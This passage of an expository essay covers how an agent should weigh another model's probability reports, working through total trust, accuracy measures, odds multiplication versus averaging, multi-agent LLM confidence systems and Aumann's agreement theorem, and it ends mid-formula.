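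This version assumes that the expert never has two options tied for best. Dorst and colleagues remove that assumption in a much longer proof, which still covers only cases with a finite number of possibilities.

### Why trusting each probability is not enough

It would be simpler if the receiver only had to consider claims. Dorst, in *Evidence*, had proposed such a condition, called Trust. It requires that, on learning that the expert's credence in a claim is at least t, your own credence is at least t, and it applies the same rule to credences conditional on other claims. He conjectured that Trust was equivalent to Value in general. A computer search turned up a counterexample with three possibilities, which could be three modules that might contain the bug:

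| | Module 1 | Module 2 | Module 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver's credences | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| Expert's, if the bug is in module 1 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Expert's, if the bug is in module 2 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Expert's, if the bug is in module 3 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Payoff of a bet | 29 | −3 | −13 |

The receiver meets every condition of Trust. For instance, if it learns that the expert gives module 3 at least 45%, it can rule out module 2, and its credence in module 3 rises to 0.27 / 0.44, or 61%. But it would rather refuse the bet in the last row than let the expert decide. The expert always accepts that bet, because it expects to gain 6.9, 0.3 or 0.6, depending on where the bug is, while the receiver expects the bet to lose 0.26.

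The expert accepts the bet wherever the bug is, so its acceptance gives the receiver no information that could change its mind. This happens because the receiver's credences aren't a weighted average of the credences the expert might have. To give module 2 a probability of 56%, an average would have to put about 77% of its weight on the credences the expert would have if the bug were in module 2. Any such average gives module 1 at least 18.5%, but the receiver gives it 17%. You can't detect this mismatch by testing single claims, but you can with a bet that has three different payoffs. Similarly, a coding agent might trust a second model's probability for each possible fault and still have reason to reject its estimate of the total repair cost.

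It isn't enough either for the receiver's credences to be an average of the expert's possible credences, since a 50-50 receiver meets that condition with the anti-expert. The expert's credences in different cases must also be compatible with each other. Suppose an expert always gives 50% to whichever of three modules contains the bug. It splits the rest evenly, except that when the bug is in module 2 it gives 37.5% to module 1 and 12.5% to module 3. This expert always gives the right module the highest probability, yet no receiver can totally trust it. Consider a bet that pays 5 if the bug is in module 1, loses 1 if it is in module 2 and loses 10 if it is in module 3. The expert accepts only when the bug is in module 2, so it loses whenever it accepts. If it instead gave 31.25% to module 1 and 18.75% to module 3 in that case, it would refuse the bet, and a receiver that gave each module a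 third could totally trust it.

Dorst and colleagues give the general condition. Each set of credences the expert might have must be a weighted average of what the expert would think on learning that this set is its own, and the other sets it thinks it might have. A modest expert can therefore give some weight to the other sets, but it must also give weight to its own informed judgement.

### Deferring to the more accurate agent

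The natural reason to let someone else decide is that you expect them to be closer to the truth, and Value implies this expectation. Choosing a credence can be treated as a decision whose payoff is set by a proper scoring rule. The expert always chooses its own credence, because it expects that to score best. A receiver that satisfies Value must therefore expect the expert's credence to score at least as well as its own.

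The converse needs more than one scoring rule, because a receiver can expect an expert to score at least as well as itself on every claim under one rule and still not want the expert to bet for it. Dorst and colleagues give an example that again fits three modules. If the bug is in module 1 or module 2, the expert gives the three modules 90%, 10% and 0%. If it is in module 3, the expert gives them 40%, 10% and 50%, which are also the receiver's credences. On module 1, the receiver expects a Brier penalty of 0.24 for itself and 0.165 for the expert, and it expects the expert to do at least as well on every other claim. But on learning that the expert gives module 1 at least 90%, the receiver raises its own credence only to 80%, so it wouldn't want the expert to spend 85 cents of the receiver's money on a ticket that pays a dollar if the bug is in module 1.

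The Brier score doesn't reflect this because it averages over bets at all prices. Suppose a ticket pays one dollar if a claim is true. A forecaster with credence r will buy it at any price below r. If the claim is true, the forecaster misses a gain of 1 − c whenever the price c is above r. When all prices from 0 to 1 are equally likely, the average missed gain is (1 − r)²/2, which is half the Brier penalty. If the claim is false, the average loss from buying tickets is r²/2, again half the penalty. So an expert with a better expected Brier score makes better buying decisions on average over all prices, but may still make worse ones at 85 cents. Other proper scoring rules weight prices differently, and one that put most of its weight on prices between 80 and 90 cents would favour the receiver.

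This is why the equivalence has to cover every reasonable measure of accuracy. Dorst and colleagues proved that you totally trust an expert about a quantity if and only if you expect the expert's estimate to be at least as accurate as yours on every proper measure. The measures have to cover estimates of quantities as well as probabilities of claims, as the bet with three payoffs showed. Some philosophers, including James Joyce and Richard Pettigrew, have argued that the Brier score is the only reasonable measure. If they are right, you can expect an expert to be more accurate and still have good reason not to let it decide. Dorst and colleagues prefer to conclude that many measures are reasonable.

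Their theorem scores one estimate at a time. Molinari (2023), in *A global accuracy characterisation of trust*, proves a version that gives all of an agent's estimates a single score. The score, due to Jason Konek, treats an opinion as a disposition to accept some gambles and refuse others. It adds up the amounts at stake in the losing gambles the agent would accept and the winning gambles it would refuse, and it can weight the gambles in different ways. A receiver totally trusts an expert if and only if it expects the expert to do at least as well on every proper score of this kind. Molinari also shows that if trust fails for one gamble, it fails for a range of gambles with similar payoffs, although the range could be narrow.

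### Trusting a forecaster about rain

Few experts deserve trust about everything. Total trust about a single question works differently from the global kind, even when the expert has no doubts about itself. In an example from *local trust*, a forecaster called Alice gives one of four probabilities for rain:

| Alice's forecast | How often she gives it | How often it then rains |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1/15 | 100% |
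| 75% | 1/3 | 70% |
| 25% | 2/5 | 25% |
| 0% | 1/5 | 0% |

Before you hear Alice's forecast, your credence in rain is 40%. If she reports 75%, you should move to 70%, so you don't satisfy Reflection. But you should still let her place your bets on rain. Suppose a ticket costs 72 cents and pays a dollar if it rains, and Alice buys it when her forecast is 75% or 100%. You expect to lose 2 cents on each ticket she buys at 75% and gain 28 cents on each one she buys at 100%, for an average gain of 1.2 cents per ticket offered. If you decided without her forecast, you would never buy a ticket, because your credence would still be 40%.

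Even though she is overconfident, you wouldn't do better at any price by deciding for yourself, because it rains on exactly 75% of the days when her forecast is 75% or more. Her purchases break even at a price of 75 cents, and above that she buys only when she is certain. But if it rained any less often after a forecast of 75%, with everything else in the table unchanged, her purchases at just under 75 cents would lose you money.

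Global trust in an expert with no self-doubt would require Reflection, but trusting her only about rain does not. Suppose a ticket is void unless Alice's forecast is exactly 75%. She would buy it on your behalf at 72 cents, and you would expect to lose 2 cents whenever it counted. But the ticket's payoff depends on her forecast as well as the weather, so you can refuse to let her buy it and still trust her about rain.

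When you move Alice's 75% to 70%, you are using what you know about Alice, even if you know nothing about the weather that she doesn't. You expect a Brier penalty of 0.145 for your updated credence, 0.146 for hers and 0.24 for the one you started with, so nearly all the benefit comes from listening to her and very little from correcting her. In other cases the correction can matter much more. Herrmann and colleagues describe an agent so underconfident that its credence is 60% when you would be certain of rain and 40% when you would be certain of none. If you started at 50%, you would let it make a bet on rain for you, since its credence is always on the correct side of 50%. But on hearing 60%, you should raise your own credence to 100%.

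A narrow specialist model is in much the same position as Alice. Suppose a small model only predicts whether a patch will break the build, and has the same track record as Alice. If the coding agent must set up an automatic gate in advance, it should let the specialist's probabilities control it. If the agent can read each forecast before acting, it should treat a forecast of 75% as 70%.

The coding agent would need a long record to do this well. It would take about 340 cases in which the specialist forecast 75% to tell a true rate of 70% from one of 75% with reasonable confidence. The theory also has a gap. Dorst and colleagues proved that anyone willing to let an expert make every decision on a question totally trusts it on that question, but they only conjectured the converse. For bets on a single yes-or-no question, like Alice's, one can check the converse price by price.

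### Trusting a later self

A similar inequality appears in work on how a computer program should assign probabilities to mathematical claims it hasn't yet had time to check. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, describe an algorithm that revises such probabilities every day. It does so in such a way that no efficient trader betting against it can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. On day n it might consider a claim φ_n about a distant digit of π, which it will have worked out by some much later day f(n). The self-trust theorem relates its present probabilities to its later ones:

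E_n[1(φ_n) · Ind(P_f(n)(φ_n) > p_n)] ≳ p_n · E_n[Ind(P_f(n)(φ_n) > p_n)].

E_n is the algorithm's expectation on day n, and 1(φ_n) is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it isn't. P_f(n) gives its probabilities on the later day. Ind is a blurred threshold, which climbs from 0 to 1 as the later probability rises from p_n to slightly above it. The sign ≳ means that any shortfall on the left shrinks to zero as n grows. Dividing through gives a rough reading: supposing that its later probability for the claim will be above p_n, the algorithm's present probability is at least p_n. (The division is safe only if the right-hand expectation doesn't itself shrink to zero.)

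The threshold has to be blurred because a claim can be about the algorithm itself. An example is the claim "on day f(n), my probability for this claim will not be above p". If the later probability is above p, the claim is false, so a sharp threshold would require a probability of at least p for something certainly false. With a blurred threshold, the later probability can stay so close to p that the contradiction has almost no weight.

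This has the form of total trust, but it is weaker. It concerns one claim at a time, and the three-module bet showed that trusting someone on separate claims doesn't justify trusting them with every decision. It also holds only in the limit, so it guarantees nothing about any particular day. Finally, it applies only to one kind of reasoner and its own future, so a coding agent can't use it to justify trusting a different model, whose probabilities may have come from a different process.

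### How much the standard demands

A receiver that satisfies Value must be willing to delegate whatever the possible gains and losses. Suppose a model reports 99.9% for some patches, and the coding agent thinks that 99% of these are safe. The model might still be far better than the agent at telling good patches from bad ones. But if merging gains 1 when the patch is safe and loses 500 when it isn't, the model would merge at 99.9%, and the agent would expect to lose about 4 on each merge. Merging a patch that might delete a customer's data is roughly this kind of decision. So the demand that trust hold for every decision matters in practice, though few real sources could meet it.

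Herrmann and colleagues, including Levinstein, who co-wrote the original proposal, accept that total trust is rare in practice. They suggest delegating whenever it does better on average over the decisions the receiver expects to face. An agent could then let a specialist approve routine patches while deciding on the dangerous ones itself. This condition is much easier to meet than total trust, but the receiver now has to forecast which decisions will come up, and a rare disaster missing from that forecast won't count against the specialist. Herrmann and colleagues also point out that learning whom to trust by trial and error becomes less practical as the stakes rise.

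Delegating can also change which decisions come up. In one example, two agents have the same beliefs and values, but one can open two extra boxes with guaranteed prizes. Delegating to that agent is worthwhile even though its judgment is no better. Value doesn't account for this benefit because it compares the two agents on the same set of options.

It also assumes that the decision will combine the expert's probabilities with the receiver's own payoffs. That is reasonable if the coding agent asks for a number and applies its own payoffs, but it is a much bigger assumption if the second model decides whether to merge, since its values may differ from the receiver's. Whether a receiver satisfies Value depends on its own credences about the expert, which may be wrong. A receiver that badly overrates a model can satisfy every condition here and still end up worse off by delegating to it.

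These difficulties matter most when the receiver has to hand over a decision before hearing the report. If the receiver can hear the report first, it expects to do at least as well by updating on the report and deciding for itself. To update, it needs only a likelihood ratio for the report, so it doesn't have to regard the reporter as an expert.

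## Treating the report as evidence to be weighed

A receiver that treats a report as evidence, as it would a thermometer reading, needs some idea of how the reports vary with the truth. The coding agent had such an idea when it first raised its probability from 40% to 70%. Philosophers call this kind of update "conditioning on the report".

The likelihood ratio is hard to get. To condition properly on anything it might hear, a receiver needs a probability for every possible report in every possible situation. *Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues, 2016) shows that even with two yes-or-no claims and two peers who round their credences to the nearest tenth, there are more than 300,000 combinations. A receiver that has only just met the reporter has no record from which to estimate these probabilities. It therefore needs a shortcut, and the two main candidates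 are multiplying the odds and averaging the probabilities.

### Multiplying the odds

The shortcut that Easwaran and colleagues propose is called Upco, short for "updating on the credences of others". In the simplest case, the receiver multiplies its own odds on a claim by the reporter's odds:

new odds = p/(1 − p) × q/(1 − q),

where p is the receiver's credence and q is the reporter's. As a probability, this is pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)). George Boole published the formula in 1857. The coding agent's 40% corresponds to odds of two to three, and the second model's 80% to odds of four to one. The product is eight to three, so the coding agent moves to about 73%.

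In the original example, the figure "80%" was only the name of a signal. Upco treats the figure as a probability q, with the assumption that the chance of hearing q is proportional to q if the claim is true and to 1 − q if it is false. For a reporter who rounds to the nearest tenth, the probability of hearing 80% is then 8/55 if the claim is true and 2/55 if it is false. The ratio is 4, which matches the odds the reporter stated. Many other patterns of reporting give the same ratio. For example, a cautious reporter who nearly always says something close to 50% could also be four times as likely to say 80% when the claim is true as when it is false.

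Suppose a receiver starts at 50% and two models independently report 80%. Its odds become 1 × 4 × 4, or 16 to 1, which is about 94% and higher than either report. Easwaran and colleagues call this synergy and defend it with an example from the philosopher David Christensen. A doctor is 97% confident in a dosage and asks an equally qualified colleague, who independently arrives at 96%. Averaging would lower the doctor's confidence slightly, even though she has just learned that a second competent person got the same answer. Upco raises it to over 99.8%.

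Multiplying your opinion about an unknown chance by another person's effectively adds their evidence to yours, a result that *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) attributes to Franz Dietrich. Suppose two agents want to know how often a flaky test fails, and both start out thinking every failure rate equally likely. One runs the test 10 times and sees 2 failures, so its credence in a failure rate x is proportional to x²(1 − x)⁸. The other sees 3 failures in 20 runs, which gives x³(1 − x)¹⁷. The product is x⁵(1 − x)²⁵, exactly the opinion of someone who had seen all 30 runs. But this works only if the agents exchange their whole distributions. If they exchanged only their best estimates of the failure rate, neither would learn how many runs the other had done.

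A similar error occurs if the receiver asks too narrow a question. Easwaran and colleagues imagine that you have no idea when Bob's birthday is, and Alice tells you it is either 8 or 9 April, with 50% credence in each. If you apply the simple formula to the claim that it is 8 April, her 50% counts as even odds, so your credence stays at 1 in 365. The remedy is to multiply the two agents' credences for each of the 365 days and rescale the products to add up to 1, which gives you 50% for each of Alice's two dates. So a repair agent looking for a bug among a hundred modules should ask for a probability for every module, because a report of 50% for one module alone could be very informative or not informative at all.

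### Reports that rest on the same evidence

The move to 94% depends on the two reports being independent given the truth; that is, if you already knew whether the patch was safe, hearing one report would not help you predict the other. Suppose instead that both models read only the same test log and reason about it in the same way. The first report takes the receiver from 50% to 80%. The second report would match the first whether or not the patch was safe, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the receiver should stay at 80%.

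Most real cases fall between these two. Two models may share a general expectation about patches and have separate evidence about this one. In plain Upco, a report of 50% counts as no evidence either way. Easwaran and colleagues move this break-even point to the shared expectation. In their example, three friends in Southern California all know that it is sunny there on 80% of days, so if one reports an 80% chance of sun on Saturday, the others learn nothing. The receiver should therefore divide the odds of each report by the odds of the shared expectation before multiplying. If everyone knows that 80% of patches are safe, a report of 90% contributes a factor of 9/4 rather than 9.

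Adjusting the break-even point also corrects for bias. If the coding agent thinks the second model is overconfident and would report 60% even with no evidence, the coding agent can set the break-even point at 60%. The report of 80% then raises the coding agent's probability from 40% to 64%, rather than to 73%.

Agents that have already talked to each other pose a harder problem. Suppose you are at 80%, and two peers with separate evidence are each at 60%. If you hear from both, you should go to 90%. But if the peers compare notes first, each rises to 69%, and if you then multiply in both of their new credences, you end up at 95%, as if you had heard from four such peers instead of two. In a pipeline where every agent reads the previous agents' messages, this double counting can happen at every step. You can't detect this mistake from the numbers alone, because an agent could have reached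 69% either on its own or after a conversation.

A receiver that suspects some overlap can raise each reporter's odds to a power below 1. Easwaran and colleagues suggest that if five peers provide only as much evidence as three independent ones, each should get an exponent of 3/5. The exponent makes a large difference when there are many reports. If ten models each report 80% to a receiver whose own probability is 50%, plain Upco gives odds of about a million to one. If the ten provide only as much evidence as three independent models, the odds are 64 to 1. Errors by different language models tend to coincide, so the lower figure is probably closer to correct, but the receiver can't work out the right exponent from the reports alone.

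### Averaging the probabilities

Averaging avoids this question. The receiver's new credence is

w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ,

where the p's are everyone's credences, including its own, and the weights add up to 1. The method goes back to Stone, who proposed it in 1961 as a way to represent the opinion of a group. DeGroot (1974) was among those who turned it into a rule for changing one's own mind. It is easy to compute, and the weights have an obvious meaning: a receiver that puts nearly all the weight on itself is stubborn, and one that puts nearly all of it on the reporter is deferring.

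Averaging is also robust. If ten models report 80% because nine of them copied the first, the average of their reports is still 80%. And the Brier penalty of an average is never worse than the average of the individual penalties. The coding agent's 40% and the second model's 80% average to 60%. If the patch is safe, the penalty for 60% is 0.16, while the two agents' penalties average 0.20. If it is unsafe, the figures are 0.36 and 0.40. So a receiver that averages never has a higher penalty than the expected penalty from picking a reporter at random. Upco has no such guarantee. It combines the same two reports into 73%, and if the patch is unsafe, its penalty is 0.53, which is higher than the agents' average of 0.40.

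The value of this robustness depends on the decision. Suppose again that merging a patch gains 1 if it is safe and loses 500 if it isn't, and that ten models have reported 80%. A receiver that multiplies will merge, and should expect to lose about 99 if the models all relied on the same log. A receiver that averages will refuse, and will forgo a gain of about 1 if the models had separate evidence. With gains and losses like these, a receiver would need very good evidence of independence to justify multiplying.

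The most obvious cost is that a weighted average can never leave the range of the reports, so a receiver that averages can never become more confident than its most confident source. It therefore treats the second doctor's agreement as worthless at best. Averaging also ignores the size of a majority in a way that is hard to defend. Suppose each of ten independent jurors is right 80% of the time and all ten vote the same way. As Easwaran and colleagues point out, this is exactly as strong as a vote of 1,010 to 1,000 among similar jurors, because opposing votes cancel and leave ten over. An average gives 80% in the first case and barely more than 50% in the second. (Of course, anyone faced with a real vote of 1,010 to 1,000 should doubt that the jurors were as independent and reliable as they had assumed.)

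The order in which reports arrive can matter too. Suppose a receiver at 30% meets one peer at 50% and another at 80%, each time moving to the midpoint between its own credence and the peer's. It ends up at 60% if it meets them in that order and at 52.5% in reverse. Averaging all three numbers at once gives 53.3%. Upco gives 63% in either order. A receiver can avoid the problem by keeping a list of everyone it has heard from and recomputing the average, but it then has to remember whose opinions its credence already includes.

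The result of averaging can also depend on whether you average before or after seeing other evidence. Suppose one agent thinks that each of two coins has a 1/3 probability of landing heads, another thinks that each has a 2/3 probability, and both regard the tosses as independent. If you average their probabilities for the four possible outcomes, the tosses are no longer independent under the averaged probabilities. When you see the first coin land heads, your probability of heads on the second rises from 1/2 to 5/9. If you had waited to see the first toss before averaging, that probability would have stayed at 1/2.

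The answer 5/9, which Easwaran and colleagues count as a fault, is right in some cases. If a receiver thinks that one of the agents is right about both coins but doesn't know which, the first head is evidence for the agent who thought heads more likely, and Bayes' rule gives exactly 5/9. So averaging suits a receiver that is unsure whom to believe, while multiplying suits one that thinks each reporter has separate information.

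### Two experts at once

The two attitudes conflict when a receiver regards both reporters as experts. Suppose you would adopt either of two forecasters' probabilities for rain if you heard only that one. Gallow's *No One Can Serve Two Epistemic Masters* proves that you can't also plan to average their probabilities if you hear both, unless you are certain that their forecasts will be identical.

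To prove this, let A and B be the two forecasts, which you haven't heard yet, and let E be your expectation. You plan to give A some weight w, strictly between 0 and 1, and B the rest, whatever the forecasts turn out to be.

1. If you learn only that A is x, deference requires your credence in rain to be x. Your plan implies that it is wx + (1 − w)E[B | A = x]. The two are equal only if E[B | A = x] = x, and in the same way E[A | B = y] = y.
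2. The first of these equations gives E[AB] = E[A²], and the second gives E[AB] = E[B²].
3. So E[(A − B)²] = E[A²] − 2E[AB] + E[B²] = 0. A square is never negative, so you must be certain that A and B are equal.

An example shows where the plan fails. Suppose you start at 50%, and two forecasters with independent evidence each report either 80% or 20%. You would adopt either report on its own. If the first forecaster says 80%, you should expect the second to agree with probability 0.68. Conditioning on both reports takes you to 94% if they agree and 50% if they disagree. The average of these, 0.68 × 94% + 0.32 × 50%, is 80%, which is why you could adopt the first report before hearing the second. If you planned to stay at 80% when they agreed, your expected credence would be only about 70%, and moving to 80% on the first report would be unjustified. In this example, averaging the two reports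 gives the right answer only when the forecasters disagree.

Wroński and Gyenis (2024), in *How to serve two epistemic masters*, extend the impossibility result to a wider class of rules for combining forecasts. The ways out they consider include a weaker notion of trust and rules whose combined forecast can fall outside the range of the individual forecasts. They also find it odd that, under Gallow's conditions, whether you can trust one expert depends on the features of the other.

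Upco can give a result outside the range of the credences it combines, and a version of it allows a receiver to defer to each of two experts. Suppose a receiver and two other agents share everything they know and agree on 70%. The other two then collect separate evidence. Since each of them knows everything the receiver does and more, the receiver should adopt the credence of whichever returns first. If both return and report 80%, the receiver should multiply their odds and divide once by the odds they all started from, which gives 4 × 4 / (7/3), or about 6.9 to 1, which is 87%. This rule is Upco with the break-even point at the receiver's own 70%. A coding agent that sends two reviewers to inspect different parts of a repository is in roughly this position, provided the reviewers don't talk to each other first.

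### Whether an expert's view replaces your own reasons

Philosophers also disagree about what a receiver should do with its own reasons when it hears from an authority. Linda Zagzebski, drawing on Joseph Raz's theory of authority, holds that the authority's view should replace the receiver's reasons rather than be added to them, which is known as preemption. Jennifer Lackey and others defend the total evidence view, on which the authority's view is one more reason to weigh along with the receiver's own. If the second model is an authority on the patch, then under preemption the coding agent should adopt the 80% and disregard what it read in its own files, while on the total evidence view it should weigh the 80% together with what it read.

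The main argument for preemption is that if an authority is right more often than you are, any compromise between its view and yours will tend to take you away from the truth.

Suppose that the second model's verdicts on patches are right 90% of the time, the coding agent's are right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. They will agree on 66% of patches, and their shared verdict will be right 95% of the time. When they disagree, the second model will be right 79% of the time. So the coding agent should never reverse the second model's verdict, and to that extent the argument for deferring is right. But if the coding agent ignored its own verdict, it would be 90% confident in both cases. If it needed 85% confidence to merge, it would wrongly merge patches that the second model approved and it had judged bad. Using its own verdict improves the expected Brier penalty only slightly,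 from 0.090 to 0.084.

Even that gain disappears if the second model has already taken the coding agent's evidence into account, and both views then lead to the same number. Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether the authority's view already reflects your reasons, which varies from case to case.

In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) argues for the total evidence view when the authority is an AI system and the receiver is a person. He thinks the usual objections to preemption are more serious here. An authority may have missed something a layperson knows, and an AI system's impressive record encourages users to assume it has missed nothing. People can become trapped in communities that trust bad authorities, and Lange thinks this is harder to notice with AI systems because they don't hesitate or show self-doubt. And a doctor who gives up her own reasoning for an AI system's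 unexplained diagnosis may be left with no reasons.

The point about self-doubt fits an image classifier better than a language model, because a language model can state a low confidence or write out its reasoning. But the point about missed evidence applies to AI receivers as much as to people.

Lange proposes that a user should defer to a reliable AI system by default, but withhold or reconsider deference in four situations: the question lies outside the domain in which the system has been validated, there is evidence of bias or repeated errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user has evidence that the system plausibly didn't consider. The checklist is usable, but it is closer to preemption than its name suggests. The user simply defers when none of the four conditions holds, and the rule gives no guidance on how far to move when one does. A Bayesian receiver would use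 the same four facts to adjust the likelihood ratio.

Lange also cites a model by Bokros (2021) that supports the total evidence view on grounds of accuracy. To see how such an argument works, suppose the coding agent is 70% sure that the second model is an authority on this repository. The best credence is the reported 80% if the second model is an authority, and the agent's own 40% if it isn't. The agent minimizes its expected Brier penalty by adopting the weighted average, 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 40% = 68%. It should adopt the full 80% only if it is certain of the second model's authority.

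However, the weight in this calculation can't stay fixed, because an absurd report, like the forecast of eggplants, should make the agent less sure that it is dealing with an authority. The calculation also accounts for only one kind of doubt, whether the second model is an authority. If the agent's own files contain evidence that the second model lacks, and that evidence also supports the patch, the right credence could be above 80%, which is higher than any average the calculation can produce.

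### Two systems that weigh a peer's confidence

Engineers have built versions of this weighing into teams of language models. *CONCAT* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses it to decide which agents should read each other's answers. Five agents answer a question separately. The system groups those that gave the same answer, picks the most confident member of each group as its leader, and predicts how much each leader would gain from reading each other leader's answer. It then drops the links with the lowest predicted gains.

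The prediction starts from Bayes' rule. Suppose an agent has confidence 0.6 in its own answer and a peer has confidence 0.8 in a different one. If the agent is right and the peer is wrong, the product of the probabilities is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. If the peer is right and the agent is wrong, it is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. Assuming one of them is right, the probability that it is the peer is 0.32 / 0.44, or about 73%. This is the same Upco calculation the coding agent made when it heard 80%, since an agent that is 60% confident that a patch is unsafe gives a 40% probability that it is safe.

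Ma and colleagues list the assumptions in an appendix. The right answer must be one of the two on offer, which is a strong assumption for a maths problem with countless wrong answers. The agents' beliefs must be independent given the right answer, although here they all run on the same underlying model. And an agent's confidence must equal its probability of being right, but the system measures confidence as the average probability of the words in the agent's response, which is not the probability that the answer is right.

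The paper also measures the gain against the wrong baseline. It subtracts the agent's original confidence from its confidence after the update, which gives 0.73 − 0.60 = 0.13 in the example. But once the peer is known to disagree, the agent's own answer is no longer 60% likely to be right. Suppose the peer's confidence were 0.65. By the same calculation, the peer's answer would be 55% likely to be right and the agent's own 45%, so the agent should switch. Yet the formula gives about −0.05, which marks the exchange as harmful. The system actually uses a rough adaptation of the formula, with extra terms for a model's tendency to stick to its first answer and for its openness to correction. In the original example, this score is 0.76 rather than 0.13, so it can at most rank the links.

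The experiments suggest that the ranking adds little. With Qwen2.5-14B, a small open-weight model, CONCAT averaged 86.0% accuracy on three benchmarks and took half as long as a system in which all the agents debate. A variant that dropped links at random averaged 85.8% and was slightly faster. It also did better than CONCAT on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and Ma and colleagues attribute this result to poorly calibrated confidence. Having only one leader speak for each group accounted for most of the time saved.

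*UMAS* uses peers' confidence to measure the uncertainty of a whole team's answer. An agent's confidence here is the log-probability of its entire response, a negative number that is closer to zero when the model is surer of its words. When an agent revises its answer after reading a peer's, the method calculates

(peer's confidence − agent's confidence) / agent's confidence,

squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1 with an S-shaped function, and subtracts it from 1 to get a trust weight. If there are several peers, it averages their squeezed scores before subtracting. The agent's running confidence then becomes a weighted average of its old value and the confidence of its new response.

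If an agent's confidence is −20 and its peer's is −10, the ratio is −0.5 and the trust weight is 0.62. A revised answer with a confidence of −12 would then move the agent's running confidence from −20 to about −15. If the peer's confidence were −40, the trust weight would be 0.27, and the same revision would move the running confidence only to about −18. The weight peaks at 0.73, when the peer is completely certain of every word, so some of the agent's earlier doubt always remains.

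The method isn't conditioning in the strict sense, because it never estimates how probable the peer's response would be if the answer were right or wrong. It still seems to work reasonably well. With Llama 4 Scout, the best existing method gave a wrong answer a higher uncertainty score than a right one 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Averaging the agents' confidence over the whole conversation raised this to 70%, and adding the trust weights raised it to 75%. With GPT-4o mini, the trust weights added only 2.5 points. Most of the improvement therefore came from using the whole conversation.

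The trust weights assume that peers are cooperative and that confidence means the same thing for every agent. The paper notes that this fails when one agent proposes and another criticizes, since a confident criticism is a reason to doubt the answer. It also concedes that the method can't detect an error that all the agents share and are confident about. CONCAT has the same weakness, because agents that make the same mistake end up in one group, whose leader then has no one to disagree with. Neither system records what each agent read, so neither can distinguish two agents misled by the same file from two that checked the answer separately.

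## Exchanging calibrated probabilities until the agents agree

After the first report, the coding agent can send back its own probability, let the second model revise, and continue until the two probabilities match. For this to work, each agent has to infer what information led the other to its probability.

In the earlier calibration example, the second model gave all 100 patches an 80% chance of being safe. But 70% were safe in the half that the coding agent had initially put at 40%, and 90% were safe in the other half. The coding agent should therefore move to 70% or 90% when it hears 80%, depending on which half the patch is in. If it replies "70%", that reveals the half, and the second model should move to 70% too. The second model shouldn't multiply the coding agent's odds by its own, because the 70% already takes its 80% into account. The agents now agree without having shared the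 contents of the files they read.

### Aumann's theorem

The classic result about such exchanges is from *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann 1976). Aumann proved that if two agents have the same prior, and their posteriors for a claim are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal, even if the agents' evidence is completely different. An agent's prior is its probability function before it gets any evidence of its own, and its posterior for a claim is its probability for that claim after conditioning on its evidence. Something is common knowledge between two agents if both know it, both know that they both know it, and so on without end.

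The proof is short:

1. Take all the possibilities that common knowledge leaves open. If the coding agent's posterior is common knowledge, it must be the same number, q, in every one of them.
2. The coding agent's evidence sorts these possibilities into groups, and the claim has probability q within each group. So it has probability q in the whole set.
3. By the same reasoning, if the second model's posterior is r, the claim has probability r in the whole set.
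4. The agents share a prior, so the claim has only one probability in that set. Therefore q = r.

Agents can make their posteriors common knowledge by announcing them in turn. Suppose one of nine commits broke a build, and each is equally likely to be the culprit. The agents want to know the probability that the culprit is commit 3 or 4, the two that changed the payment code. The coding agent can tell from its log whether the culprit is among commits 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. The second model can tell from its own log whether the culprit is among commits 1–4, among commits 5–8, or is commit 9. Each agent knows what kind of log the other has but can't read it. The culprit is in fact commit 1.

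| Speaker | Probability announced | What the announcement rules out | Commits left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | 1/3 | 7–9, where it would have said 0 | 1–6 |
| Second model | 1/2 | 5 and 6, where it would have said 0 | 1–4 |
| Coding agent | 1/3 | 4, where it would have said 1 | 1–3 |
| Second model | 1/3 | Nothing more | 1–3 |

The coding agent reports 1/3 twice, and the second report changes the second model's probability. If commit 4 were the culprit, the coding agent would have become certain after hearing 1/2, so its staying at 1/3 is evidence against commit 4. In this case, the agents reach the same answer they would have reached by comparing logs.

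Aumann gives a smaller example to show why the theorem needs common knowledge. There are four equally likely possibilities, and a claim is true in possibilities 1 and 4. The coding agent can tell 1 and 2 from 3 and 4, and the second model can tell 1, 2 and 3 from 4. If the truth is possibility 1, the coding agent's posterior is 1/2 and the second model's is 1/3. Each can work out the other's posterior, but the posteriors aren't common knowledge. The second model can't rule out possibility 3, in which the coding agent wouldn't know whether the second model was at 1/3 or at 1. If the second model announces 1/3, that rules out possibility 4. If the coding agent then replies 1/2, that rules out possibility 3, and both end up at 1/2, even though each already knew the other's original posterior.

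In *We Can't Disagree Forever*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) proved that if two agents share a prior and each has only finitely many possible bodies of evidence, such an exchange always ends in agreement. They also showed how to construct cases in which both agents repeat the same conflicting numbers for any chosen number of steps before suddenly agreeing. Two agents that keep repeating 40% and 80% to each other are therefore not necessarily ignoring each other.

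Agents also can't always tell from a reported probability how much evidence it is based on. In another of Aumann's examples, two people want to predict the next toss of a coin and initially consider every bias equally likely. One has seen three heads and a tail, and the other has seen one head and three tails, so their posteriors for heads are 2/3 and 1/3. But someone who had seen only one toss, a head, would also report 2/3. If neither person knows how many tosses the other saw, each may reasonably favour their own evidence at first, and they may need several more exchanges before their probabilities agree.

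The shared prior is the assumption most open to doubt. Aumann takes it from the economist John Harsanyi, who argued that people with the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann concedes that his theorem might count against this view, because people who respect each other's opinions still disagree strongly. He replies that they may suspect each other of systematic errors in reasoning. Two copies of one language model probably come closer to sharing a prior than two people do. But they make systematic errors too, and an agent that suspects its partner of such errors has good reason to stop short of full agreement.

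### How many messages it takes

An exchange that always ends would be of little use if it took a million messages. Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, proved that two agents with a shared prior come within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ, after at most

1 / (δε²)

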